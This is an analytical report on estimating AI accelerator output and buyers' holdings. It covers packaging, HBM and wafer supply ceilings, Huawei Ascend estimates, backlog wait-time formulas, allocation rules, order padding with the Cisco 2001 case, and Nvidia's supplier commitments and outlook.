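Estimates of Nvidia's part of the 2026 total vary even more. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 wafers, as SemiMedia (2025) reported. A later Morgan Stanley note, which circulates online as an unofficial copy, has 875,000. DigiTimes reported bookings of 800,000–850,000, according to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. But bookings can exceed what a customer ends up using, and TrendForce blamed an earlier cut in TSMC's packaging plans on customers who had overbooked. Estimates in Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* give Nvidia 53.4% of about 1.4 million wafers, or 750,000:

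750,000 × 16 × 98% ≈ 11.8 million packages

That is nearly twice the 6.6 million a year implied by Nvidia's revenue through October. One likely reason is that 16 packages per wafer is right for Blackwell but too high for Rubin. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would make 5.4 million chips, including 2.4 million Rubins, from its 595,000 wafers, or about nine chips per wafer. Some of those wafers were for other products, but Rubin packages are probably also much larger. At nine per wafer, 750,000 wafers would make about 6.8 million chips.

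Production in 2026 is probably between 6.8 million and 11.8 million chips. Most of what Nvidia sold through October was still Blackwell. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the October quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), less than a fifth of data centre revenue. But packaging lines had sped up since the start of the year, and many of the Rubins they made late in the year won't be sold until 2027. Without knowing how Nvidia divided its wafers between the two generations, an outsider can't narrow the range much.

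Some packaging wafers don't go into AI accelerators. AMD, for example, also uses CoWoS for Venice, its new server processor. Digital Citizen estimates that Venice will use 50,000 of AMD's 130,000 wafers in 2026 and 270,000 of 530,000 in 2027. Counting all of AMD's 2027 wafers as AI accelerators would give about twice the right number.

### Memory

The memory calculation is simpler:

chips = gigabytes supplied ÷ gigabytes per chip

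HBM suppliers report their sales in dollars, so converting them to gigabytes requires a price per gigabyte. Micron put the 2025 market at $35 billion. Epoch AI shifts the year by eight weeks, as for packaging, and gets $31.6 billion. HBM generally costs $10–20 per gigabyte, according to Epoch AI's pricing research. At $15, the supply was about 2.1 billion gigabytes.

Each of the B200's eight stacks contains eight memory dies, and each die holds three gigabytes, for a total of 192. The B300 has twelve dies per stack, for a total of 288:

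2.1 billion ÷ 192 ≈ 11 million B200s

2.1 billion ÷ 288 ≈ 7.3 million B300s

These figures assume all the world's HBM went into one chip model. They also depend heavily on the price of HBM. There was enough memory for 5.5 million B300s at $20 per gigabyte, or 11 million at $10.

Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market in a single quarter by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. Micron sold nearly $2 billion of HBM in its quarter to August 2025. If we assume, for illustration, that it had a fifth of the market, the whole market was worth about $10 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for July to September is $9.5 billion. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s in those months. Those chips would contain 156 million gigabytes of HBM, worth $2.3 billion at $15 per gigabyte, so this one model used about a quarter of the world's supply.

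The 2025 price is no longer reliable. In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices would rise further in 2027, according to Manufacturing Dive. If the price doubled to $30, the same $31.6 billion would buy enough memory for only 3.7 million B300s.

### Processor wafers

TSMC reports its revenue for each generation of its manufacturing process, so wafer counts are easier to estimate. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process. At about $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000.

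Blackwell uses the older 5-nanometre family, for which the same method gives about 2.2 million TSMC wafers in 2025. If each wafer yields 40 good dies of Blackwell's size, that's enough for 20 packages, since each needs two. The table compares the three ceilings, assuming in each case that the entire supply went into one type of chip.

| Input | Supply for 2025 | Chips per unit | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
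| Packaging | 600,000 wafers | 16 per wafer, 98% yield | 9.4 million Blackwells |
| Memory | 2.1 billion GB | 192 or 288 GB per chip | 11 million B200s or 7.3 million B300s |
| Processor wafers | 2.2 million wafers | 20 per wafer | 43 million Blackwells |

Packaging and memory supplies allow similar numbers of chips to be made, while the supply of processor wafers allows several times more. Epoch AI found the same pattern with a more detailed model. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into products such as phone chips.

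The model also tests the sales estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the chance that the four designers' estimated needs exceed the year's supply at about zero for packaging and 5% for memory, so the chip counts fit within what the factories could make. The counts could still be too low, because the supply that no tracked designer used could be other companies' chips, idle capacity or an error in the model.

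Processor wafers may be a tighter limit in 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers were in short supply in the third quarter, along with CoWoS. Rubin systems use both 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre silicon, so Nvidia now competes more directly with Apple for wafers. Zeng put TSMC's target 3-nanometre capacity at 165,000 wafers a month, or about two million a year, and only part of that will go to AI chips.

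### What supplier commitments show

Nvidia also discloses how much it has promised to pay its suppliers. That total rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, and Nvidia said the increase was mainly for memory. Dividing the new total by the $6,400 cost of making a B200 gives almost 44 million chips, about ten times what Nvidia sold in 2025.

The first problem with that division is time. Nvidia's filing spreads the money over several fiscal years:

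| Fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion |

Even the $92 billion due by January must include payments for goods that Nvidia will sell later, because its cost of revenue was about $29 billion in the October quarter, or less than $60 billion for two quarters at that pace.

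Some of the money also pays for factories that don't exist yet. In November Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, which makes the substrates that packages sit on. Under the agreement, Kinsus is to expand the capacity reserved for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Kinsus expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the extra capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028.

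The number of chips that memory orders could supply also depends on the price of memory. The July total includes up to $160 billion of memory purchases, according to *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (Tom's Hardware). If all of that were HBM at $15 per gigabyte, it would be enough for 37 million B300s. At $30, it would be enough for half as many. Part of the rise since April could be higher prices rather than more memory, and the published total doesn't separate the two.

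By October the commitments had reached a reported $390 billion. Shilov's article also gives a figure of $540 billion, which covers commitments to both suppliers and customers. Comparisons over time have to use the same category, because the July figure was $279 billion for supply alone but $366 billion with cloud contracts, leases, investments and capital spending included.

The commitments still show that Nvidia expects several more years of heavy demand and is willing to risk a great deal of money on it. They also suggest that rivals will find memory harder to get. But someone estimating 2026 output should give them very little weight next to the packaging and revenue figures.

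### Huawei: estimating output without revenue

Huawei sells China's leading AI chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C, but it doesn't disclose how much it earns from them. Outsiders have to base their estimates on what they know of its factories and suppliers, and those estimates differ by a factor of four for 2025. The last column of the table converts each estimate to H100-equivalents at the rates Epoch AI's figures imply, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

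| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Commerce Department | not split | not split | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given | 230,000 (910C only) |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |

Bernstein and SemiAnalysis nearly agreed on the number of chips, but SemiAnalysis expected about 40% more computing power because it thought Huawei had moved faster to the 910C.

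The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely in China, as Epoch AI suggests. Until the US tightened its export controls, Huawei got processor dies from TSMC and memory from abroad. A 910C assembled in 2025 around imported dies is a new Huawei chip, but it is not much evidence of what China's own factories can make. An analyst estimating how many Ascends Chinese companies could buy should count it, but an official assessing how well the export controls limit Chinese manufacturing might not.

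For dies made in China, the main unknown is yield, the share of dies that work. Each 910C contains two dies. If a factory printed a million dies, Huawei could build 150,000 chips at a 30% yield or 250,000 at 50%. These yields are illustrative, but estimates of domestic output can differ this much even when analysts agree on the number of wafers.

Memory also limits production, and how much depends on the size of Huawei's stockpile. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's HBM went to buyers outside Epoch AI's four tracked designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were buying ahead of new US controls. That share was worth about $2.9 billion, which at $15 per gigabyte would supply 1.5 million 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Huawei probably got only part of it, and the 38% is a rough figure. But even half that amount would have been enough for SemiAnalysis's 653,000 chips,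 so a lack of memory isn't a good reason to reject the high estimate for 2025, though it is a better reason to doubt that Huawei can keep growing once the stockpile runs out.

Epoch AI's total of 800,000 mostly follows SemiAnalysis, which had published far more detail than the others. That seems reasonable, although SemiAnalysis's figure was a projection rather than a count of finished chips.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of 910Cs in 2026. Doubling Bloomberg's own figure of 300,000 gives about 600,000, which is fewer than SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make in 2025. Doubling SemiAnalysis's figure would give 1.3 million, which neither source supports.

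## How long does a buyer wait, and what does a backlog show?

When factories can't make enough chips for everyone, a new order joins a queue. A company that ordered 100,000 chips in June may own none of them in December, so an estimate of its holdings has to allow for the wait. The simplest method divides the backlog (B), meaning orders the maker has accepted but not yet delivered, by the rate of delivery (m):

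wait = B ÷ m

If the backlog is 1.2 million chips and the maker delivers 100,000 a month, the last chip arrives after 12 months.

Rising output shortens the wait. Suppose deliveries start at a rate of m per year and grow at a continuous rate g. After t years the rate is m × e^(gt), and the total delivered over T years is:

m × (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

The maker clears the backlog when this total equals B. Solving for T gives:

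T = ln(1 + gB/m) ÷ g

For output that grows 70% a year, g is ln 1.7, or about 0.53. Using 0.70 instead is an easy mistake, and it makes the wait look too short. With a backlog equal to one year of current output, B/m is 1:

T = ln(1 + 0.53) ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.80 years, or 9.6 months

| Backlog, as months of current output | Constant output | Output grows 70% a year | Output doubles each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
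| 3 months | 3.0 months | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 5.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 9.6 months | 9.1 months |
| 24 months | 24.0 months | 16.4 months | 15.1 months |

Growth hardly matters for a short queue, but it takes almost eight months off a two-year one.

### Backlogs in dollars

Chipmakers usually give future sales in dollars, and the totals often include more than undelivered orders. In NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that November, finance chief Colette Kress said the company had "visibility" to $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Nvidia had already delivered part of that, so dividing the total by data centre revenue, then $51 billion a quarter, overstates the wait. The result is 29 months, though the full $500 billion was due within 14.

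Epoch AI's model puts Blackwell revenue up to that point at about $100 billion. The remaining $400 billion would have taken 23.5 months to sell at the pace of the time. But Nvidia reported that data centre revenue grew 110% over the following year. At that growth rate, the formula gives 14.5 months, almost exactly the period Kress had described.

A new buyer in November 2025 still couldn't have used that figure to work out how long it would wait. The total only ran through December 2026, so it left out anything customers had ordered for 2027, and Kress didn't say how much of it was firm orders.

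On the same call, Kress said that projects announced during the quarter came to 5 million GPUs. Nvidia had been selling about 360,000 packages a month, so 5 million packages would take 14 months at that pace. But Huang was counting each die as a GPU that autumn, and if Kress was too, her figure means 2.5 million packages, which would take seven months.

### Who gets the next chip?

The formula gives the time needed to clear a whole backlog. What a single buyer receives before then depends on allocation, which is how the maker divides scarce output among customers.

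The maker above has orders for 1.2 million chips and delivers 100,000 a month. Buyer X accounts for 120,000 of the chips on order, a tenth of the backlog. After six months the maker has delivered 600,000 chips.

| Allocation rule | X's situation | X has received after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 300,000 chips ahead of its order | 120,000 |
| First come, first served | 700,000 chips ahead of its order | 0 |
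| Proportional | A tenth of every delivery | 60,000 |
| Maker's choice | Depends on the maker | Anything from 0 to 120,000 |

If the maker serves customers in order, B should include only X's order and those ahead of it. With 700,000 chips ahead, X gets its first chip after seven months and its last after 8.2 months. Later orders add to the maker's backlog but don't delay X.

Under a proportional rule, later orders do slow X down. Suppose customers order another 100,000 chips every month, so that the backlog never shrinks. X's share of each delivery then falls as its own order fills up, and after six months it has received:

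120,000 × (1 − e^(−6/12)) ≈ 47,000 chips

This rule also rewards buyers who order more than they need, since a larger order earns a larger share.

The limited evidence on how Nvidia allocates its chips mostly suggests that Nvidia chooses who gets them. In late 2023, the research firm Omdia found that most server GPUs went to hyperscalers, while Dell, Lenovo and HPE couldn't get enough to fill their customers' orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA AI GPU Demand Blows Up* reported that Nvidia wanted to serve its partners outside China first. This is weak evidence, because the article says only that delivery times in China rose from "around 3 months" to "three months and in some cases even higher".

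How long a buyer waits depends on more than its size. Epoch AI notes that hyperscalers may get new chips early, but at least some neoclouds do too. Nvidia invests in neoclouds and supports them in other ways to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), Kress named the neocloud Nebius as the first customer for the Groq 3 LPX, a new inference system.

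Nvidia also influences who can afford to buy its chips. Kress said AI labs that need the support of Nvidia's balance sheet would account for roughly a quarter of its business in the following year. These labs depend on Nvidia for financing as well as for a place in the queue.

Sales figures are harder to interpret. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew 13%, while revenue from its other data centre customers grew 25%. Nvidia may have favoured the smaller buyers, or the hyperscalers may have been waiting for Rubin. Kress expected growth in hyperscaler revenue to pick up again as the supply of Rubin increased, which fits the second explanation better.

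### The H100 shortage of 2023

The H100 shortage shows how much the date of an order can matter. CoreWeave ordered $100 million of H100s in the summer of 2022 and was offering them to customers in the first quarter of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Companies that ordered a year later faced a shortage. *GPU Shortage Intensifies* describes how cloud providers had trouble finding GPUs early in 2023 and how the shortage then spread to AI companies large and small. By August, the widely read post *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023) was suggesting that GPU supply might be holding back AI as a whole.

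Late that year Omdia put the lead time for H100 servers, the time between ordering and receiving them, at 36–52 weeks. The bank UBS gave a similar figure of 8–11 months.

Suppose a company placed its first order on 1 July 2023. If those lead times already applied, its servers would have arrived between 9 March and 29 June 2024, so it would have had none by the end of December 2023. To have any H100s by then, it would have needed a lead time of less than 26 weeks.

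A proportional rule would have given the company a more favorable estimate. The end of December was 26 weeks after the order, so at constant output the company would have received between 26/52 and 26/36 of what it ordered, or 10,000 to 14,400 chips from an order of 20,000. Output was rising, so more of the deliveries came after December and the true numbers would have been a little lower.

The company could have received its whole order if Nvidia had chosen to favour it, but there was still a practical limit on how many chips it could get. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 682,000 H100s in the second half of 2023, and existing customers wanted nearly all of them. Omdia estimated that Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent had bought about 50,000 each, and Meta and Microsoft 150,000 each. If a company that first ordered in July 2023 is said to have owned more than 50,000 H100s by December,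 that implies Nvidia treated it better than Google or Amazon. This is possible, but the claim needs strong evidence.

The estimate for this company ranges from zero to perhaps 50,000 chips, depending on the allocation rule. Zero is the best starting point for an ordinary buyer, because Omdia's lead times were for servers, and server makers were the ones facing shortages. A hyperscaler with a large order at Nvidia may have waited much less. The estimate doesn't limit how many chips the company could have rented from a cloud provider.

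### Why lead times fall

The wait for an H100 fell quickly in 2024. Early in the year, UBS reported that it had dropped to 3–4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. By spring, the head of Dell's Taiwan business said it was 8–12 weeks, as Klotz reports in *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*.

It's tempting to take such a fall as proof that factories had caught up. But the wait is B ÷ m, so it can fall because m rises or because B shrinks. Suppose a maker has a million chips on order and delivers 100,000 a month, which makes the wait ten months. Any of these changes would cut it to 3.5 months:

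| Change | Backlog | Deliveries per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More supply | 1,000,000 | 286,000 |
| Smaller backlog | 350,000 | 100,000 |
| Some of both | 700,000 | 200,000 |

For the H100, the answer seems to be some of both. TSMC was expanding its packaging capacity, but its plan was to double the mid-2023 level by the end of 2024, which is too slow to explain the whole drop. Epoch AI's estimates of H100 sales rose 62% between the third and fourth quarters of 2023. If output rose by that much while the lead time fell from about 9.5 months to 3.5, the backlog changed by a factor of:

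(3.5 ÷ 9.5) × 1.62 ≈ 0.60

The backlog shrank by roughly 40%. This figure is imprecise because the dates don't match perfectly, but even if output had doubled, the backlog would have fallen by about a quarter.

Several things may have shortened the wait. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) reports that by late February 2024 some customers who had bought large quantities of H100s were reselling them. Anyone who buys from these customers doesn't have to wait in Nvidia's queue. Klotz adds that Amazon had made H100s easier to rent. US export rules may also have freed chips that would otherwise have gone to China, though Tom's Hardware doubted that this could explain such a large change.

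A backlog shrinks whenever deliveries exceed new orders, even if new orders are growing, so a shrinking backlog doesn't mean that demand is weak. Tom's Hardware warned that Nvidia's growth might cool within two or three quarters, because a company with no backlog can only sell as much as customers order at the time. The warning proved far too pessimistic, as Nvidia's data centre revenue more than doubled in fiscal 2025.

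When a chip's reported lead time gets shorter, the maker's sales over the same months can help show why. If sales rose enough to account for the change, the likely cause is increased supply. If sales were flat, customers are probably ordering less. The sales figures have to be for the same chip, because buyers may stop ordering an old model while the queue for its successor gets longer.

### Nvidia's outlook through fiscal 2028

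Nvidia now tells investors that supply limits its sales. In August 2026, Kress said that customers' forecasts implied revenue would double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but that Nvidia expected it to grow only about 70%. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year. When asked which part of the supply chain was limiting Nvidia's sales, Huang said all of it was "challenged".

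Nvidia has since raised the forecast to about 75%, in November, as Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia announced his return as chief executive on 23 November. Kress repeated the 75% on 1 December and said demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

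A seller has good reasons to say its product is scarce, since scarcity encourages customers to order early and reassures shareholders, and customers' forecasts aren't binding orders. But Nvidia has given a checkable figure for what it can supply, and so far its supply forecasts have been too low. In August it expected revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October, and the result was $115.8 billion, 7% higher.

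The shortage Nvidia describes is also smaller than it sounds. Fiscal 2027 revenue should be about $424 billion. If customers still want twice that in the following year and Nvidia grows 75%:

wanted: $424 billion × 2 = $848 billion

supplied: $424 billion × 1.75 = $742 billion

unfilled: $106 billion

The unfilled part equals only 1.7 months of sales, at an average of $62 billion a month. The true shortfall could be larger, because this amount would add to any backlog Nvidia already has, and Huang said sales would be "a lot higher" without supply limits. Some buyers waited a year in 2023, but "supply-constrained" doesn't by itself mean a wait that long.

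For anyone counting chips, there is a further problem: the 75% is growth in revenue. Nvidia is raising its prices at the start of fiscal 2028, and each new generation brings in more money for the same amount of electrical power. By Nvidia's figures, a gigawatt of data centre capacity is worth about $25 billion to it with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. If everything Nvidia sold in fiscal 2027 were Blackwell and everything in fiscal 2028 were Rubin, capacity would grow by:

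1.75 ÷ (40 ÷ 25) − 1 ≈ 9%

Rubin already made up part of fiscal 2027 sales, so the real growth should be higher than 9%, but it will probably be well below 75%. A backlog of one year's output takes 9.5 months to clear if output grows 75% a year, and 11.5 months if it grows 9%.

### Orders that take years to deliver

Some large orders take years to arrive in full, even when the buyer has a good place in the queue. In August 2026 Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million GPUs over about two years, from that quarter to the second quarter of fiscal 2029. At an even pace, Amazon would have about 430,000 of these by the end of December 2026. If deliveries grow 70% a year, it would have about 270,000. Adding all 2 million to Amazon's estimated holdings at the end of 2026 would overstate the total by more than 1.5 million.

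Such a long schedule may reflect when the customer can use the chips rather than a shortage of them. Huang said on the same call that land, power and buildings are often two or three years away. Dividing the size of an order by its delivery period therefore gives the pace the two companies agreed on, and the wait for a new customer could be longer or shorter.

### From sale to operation

Chips that have left Nvidia still have to go through a server maker and into a finished data centre, so Nvidia's sales figures include chips that are not yet in use.

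CoreWeave provides the best public evidence on the length of this delay. Epoch AI estimates the typical time between Nvidia's sale of a chip and CoreWeave's deployment of it:

| Quarter of 2025 | Estimated lag |
| --- | --- |
| January–March | 3 months |
| April–June | 3 months |
| July–September | about 2.4 months |
| October–December | about 5 weeks |

The three-month figure matches the delay that CoreWeave reported. It also fits the launch dates, since Nvidia first earned substantial revenue from the B200 in the last quarter of 2024 and CoreWeave opened its GB200 systems to customers in February 2025.

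The five-week figure depends more on judgement. Epoch AI reasons that CoreWeave couldn't afford to leave chips idle as it grew. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, enough for roughly 118,000 chips at about 2.2 kilowatts each. At $35,000 per chip, buying them all a quarter early would have tied up about $4 billion. CoreWeave also said it had deployed more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell chips "within weeks" of getting access to the data centre, but some of them may have been in storage before that.

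More recent evidence also points to a shorter lag. Hyperscalers put their first Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to Kerravala. Hyperscalers are among the most experienced buyers, and a smaller company with an unfinished building could take much longer.

The lag matters most when a fleet is growing fast, because recent purchases then make up more of the total. If a company's holdings grow at a continuous rate s and each chip takes L years to enter service, the share in operation is:

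share running = e^(−sL)

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so s was ln 3, or about 1.1. At the end of the year, 90% of the stock would be running with a five-week lag, 76% with a three-month lag, and 58% with a six-month lag. A three-month lag would mean that 15.2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were in operation, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 16 million.

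With a three-month lag, the company that ordered H100s in July 2023 would start operating them between June and September 2024. It could truthfully have said in 2023 that it had bought 20,000 H100s, even though it couldn't train anything on them for almost another year.

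## How far can a reported order be trusted?

A reported order is good evidence about a company's future holdings only if the company will take the chips. In a shortage, buyers have a reason to ask for more than they need. Reporters also use the word "order" loosely, for anything from a signed contract to an executive's plan.

### Why buyers ask for more than they need

If a maker fills half of every order, a buyer that needs 100,000 chips can ask for 200,000. The trick works only while other buyers are honest. Suppose ten buyers each need 100,000 chips, and the maker divides 500,000 among them in proportion to their orders:

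| What the buyers do | Total orders | A buyer that doubles its order gets | A buyer that doesn't gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All order 100,000 | 1.0 million | – | 50,000 |
| One orders 200,000 | 1.1 million | 90,900 | 45,500 |
| All order 200,000 | 2.0 million | 50,000 | – |

When every buyer doubles its order, each gets the same number of chips as if all had ordered honestly, but total orders are twice what the buyers need and four times what the maker can deliver. A newspaper that learned of one buyer's order would report 200,000 chips, but the buyer would receive 50,000.

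Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, proved that padding an order is rational even for a buyer that must keep whatever arrives. In their model, identical buyers place orders before the maker knows how much it can produce, and the maker rations in proportion to orders if it falls short. A buyer loses p for each unit it lacks and h for each unit left over. With unlimited supply, its best order is the quantity z for which:

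chance that z covers its need = p ÷ (p + h)

If a missing chip costs three times as much as a surplus one and supply is certain to be plentiful, the buyer should order z, the amount that covers its need 75% of the time. If the supplier might ration chips, the best order is larger than z, because ordering one more chip than z makes no difference on average when supply is plentiful and helps when supply is short.

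Only the cost of a surplus, h, discourages buyers from padding their orders. If they can cancel for free, h is close to zero and they have little reason not to pad. Lee and colleagues concluded that orders placed under rationing can have "little or even negative informational value" for the maker.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997) gives two examples of orders that overstated demand. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and many resellers cancelled once the limits ended. In the 1980s, buyers who feared a shortage of memory chips placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Buyers of AI servers can do the same. If a company asks three server makers for the same 10,000 GPUs, their combined order books will show 30,000.

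Padding can even distort sales figures. Motorola's distributors ran out of phones in the Christmas seasons of 1992 and 1993, so they ordered far too many in late 1994. Motorola delivered the phones and reported record earnings for that quarter, but many of them were sitting in warehouses. Its shares fell almost 10% when investors learned that dealers had too much stock.

Later field evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* used records of 3,251 products in a supply chain with 73 stores. When supplies ran short, stores rushed to build up their own stocks, which increased the measured swings in orders by 6–19%. But a store that runs out of one product has less at stake than an AI company that runs out of chips.

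### Cisco in 2001

Cisco, which makes internet networking equipment, had so many orders in late 2000 that it was quoting delivery times of 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001). Customers tired of waiting began to order the same equipment from several distributors, according to MHL News. Cisco mistook the duplicate orders for real demand, so it stockpiled parts, hired workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy more components.

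Then the economy slowed. Chief executive John Chambers said growth went from 70% to negative in January 2001. Customers cancelled their duplicate orders and placed few new orders, and the backlog disappeared.

In April 2001, Cisco said it expected quarterly revenue to fall about 30%, from $6.7 billion to about $4.7 billion, and expected to write off about $2.5 billion of excess inventory (Cisco 2001). Its annual report later that year put the charge at $2.25 billion (Cisco 2001). At the previous year's gross margin of 64.4%, the goods in a $6.7 billion quarter would have cost Cisco about $2.4 billion to supply, so it wrote off nearly a full quarter's worth of goods.

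Some of that charge covered parts Cisco had committed to buy but didn't yet have. By the end of July it had settled some of these commitments for about $200 million, $129 million less than it had set aside for them. It had found a use for only $49 million of the inventory it had written off.

Real demand fell too, so it is uncertain how much of the damage came from duplicate orders. Chambers compared the slump to a 100-year flood. Erica Plambeck of Stanford, who modelled double ordering with Mor Armony of New York University, told MHL News that Cisco's losses would have been much smaller if it had recognised the duplicates. In one of their examples, a maker that misreads its orders builds 20% too much capacity, though Plambeck called the model "not very realistic". The episode is strong evidence that a half-year queue can disappear within months, but it doesn't provide a percentage to subtract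 from Nvidia's orders.

### What discourages padding today

A deposit makes it expensive for a buyer to order more chips than it needs. An extra 100,000 B300s at $43,000 each would add $4.3 billion to an order. If the maker required a 20% deposit (a figure chosen for illustration), the buyer would have to pay another $860 million in advance.

Purchase contracts often become binding only near the delivery date. Lee and colleagues describe a common type in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer can change that figure by up to 30% 14 weeks before delivery, then change the new figure by up to 15% 10 weeks before delivery, when the order becomes binding. A first forecast of 100,000 chips can therefore end as an order for anything between 59,500 and 149,500, so a leaked figure is hard to interpret without its date.

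The maker can also stop rewarding large orders. General Motors, for example, divided scarce cars among dealers according to their past sales. In an April 2026 interview, Jensen Huang said Nvidia filled orders according to when customers placed them and whether their data centres were ready (24/7 Wall St., *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*, 2026). Customers with unfinished sites may get lower priority, according to an account of the interview on the forum SemiWiki.

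Under such a rule, a buyer gains nothing by doubling its order, but it gains by ordering before it is sure it needs the chips. Checking the buyer's site reduces that advantage, because a buyer with nowhere to put the chips can't keep its place at the front of the queue.

Huang had a reason to stress fairness, since customers who suspect Nvidia of favouritism may order more than they need or turn to rivals such as AMD (Fortune, 2024). The rule also leaves Nvidia some discretion, because Nvidia considers customers' forecasts as well as their orders and judges whether a site is ready.

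Nvidia has a stronger reason to look for padding than Cisco had. Its supply commitments, $390 billion according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), are more than 13 times its cost of revenue for the October quarter. If its customers' orders disappeared, Nvidia would still have to pay its suppliers or negotiate its way out.

Other features of the market make it cheaper to pad orders. Huang said Nvidia doesn't raise its prices when demand rises, so during a shortage a buyer with too many chips may be able to rent them out at a profit. In August 2026 Nvidia said its average wait for payment had risen to 60 days because it had given certain investment-grade customers longer to pay for large purchases. Nvidia had also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs, so some buyers are ordering partly with its money. Cisco also financed its customers, though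 eWeek put its outstanding loans to service providers at only $475 million.

Customers can inflate their forecasts more easily than their orders. Nvidia's claim that demand will double in fiscal 2028 is based on those forecasts, and the company expects its supply to grow by 75%. Because 2 ÷ 1.75 is about 1.14, the whole shortage would be imaginary if customers were overstating their needs by only 14%. There's no public evidence that they are, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

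### What counts as an order

Contracts vary, but most reported orders fit one of these descriptions:

| Type | What the buyer has usually agreed to | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm purchase order | To buy a stated quantity, subject to cancellation terms | The part due by the date of the estimate |
| Option | Nothing yet, but it may buy on agreed terms | Nothing until the buyer uses it |
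| Letter of intent | To negotiate | Nothing |
| Multi-year framework | General terms, sometimes with a minimum purchase | Any minimum, spread over the term |
| Announced plan | Nothing | Nothing without other evidence of purchases |

A single statement can mix several of these. In August 2026 Nvidia said it had purchase orders for its Rubin systems from every major hyperscaler, but gave no quantities. It also said OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" came to about 12 gigawatts. At PORTS-Pike, 4.25 gigawatts corresponds to about 1.5 million GPUs, and at that ratio OpenAI's total is:

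12 ÷ 4.25 × 1.5 million ≈ 4.2 million GPUs

Nvidia didn't say how much of this was existing and how much was planned, so the firm part could be far below 4.2 million.

Meta's purchases show how uncertain a plan can be. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, according to Epoch AI. Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000, about a third fewer. Omdia's estimate may be wrong, and Meta may have bought some Blackwell GPUs instead, but Meta never confirmed that it had reached its target.

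Chinese buyers also need government permission, which can be mistaken for a purchase. In January 2026 Beijing allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to Tom's Hardware. But in the quarter to July, Nvidia's H200 sales to China were less than 1% of its data centre revenue, or under $890 million. At $25,600 each, that's fewer than 35,000 chips. A year earlier, Kress had also said that large Chinese orders "never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

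### Amazon's two million GPUs

Amazon's deployment of another 2 million Nvidia GPUs, which Kress announced in August 2026, is due to finish in the second quarter of fiscal 2029. Counting the quarter of the announcement, it covers eight fiscal quarters:

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 GPUs per quarter

Nvidia was probably counting packages rather than dies. Its figures for PORTS-Pike from the same call imply about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, fairly close to the 2.2 kilowatts that a Blackwell package uses at CoreWeave. If Nvidia was counting dies, Amazon would receive only 125,000 packages a quarter.

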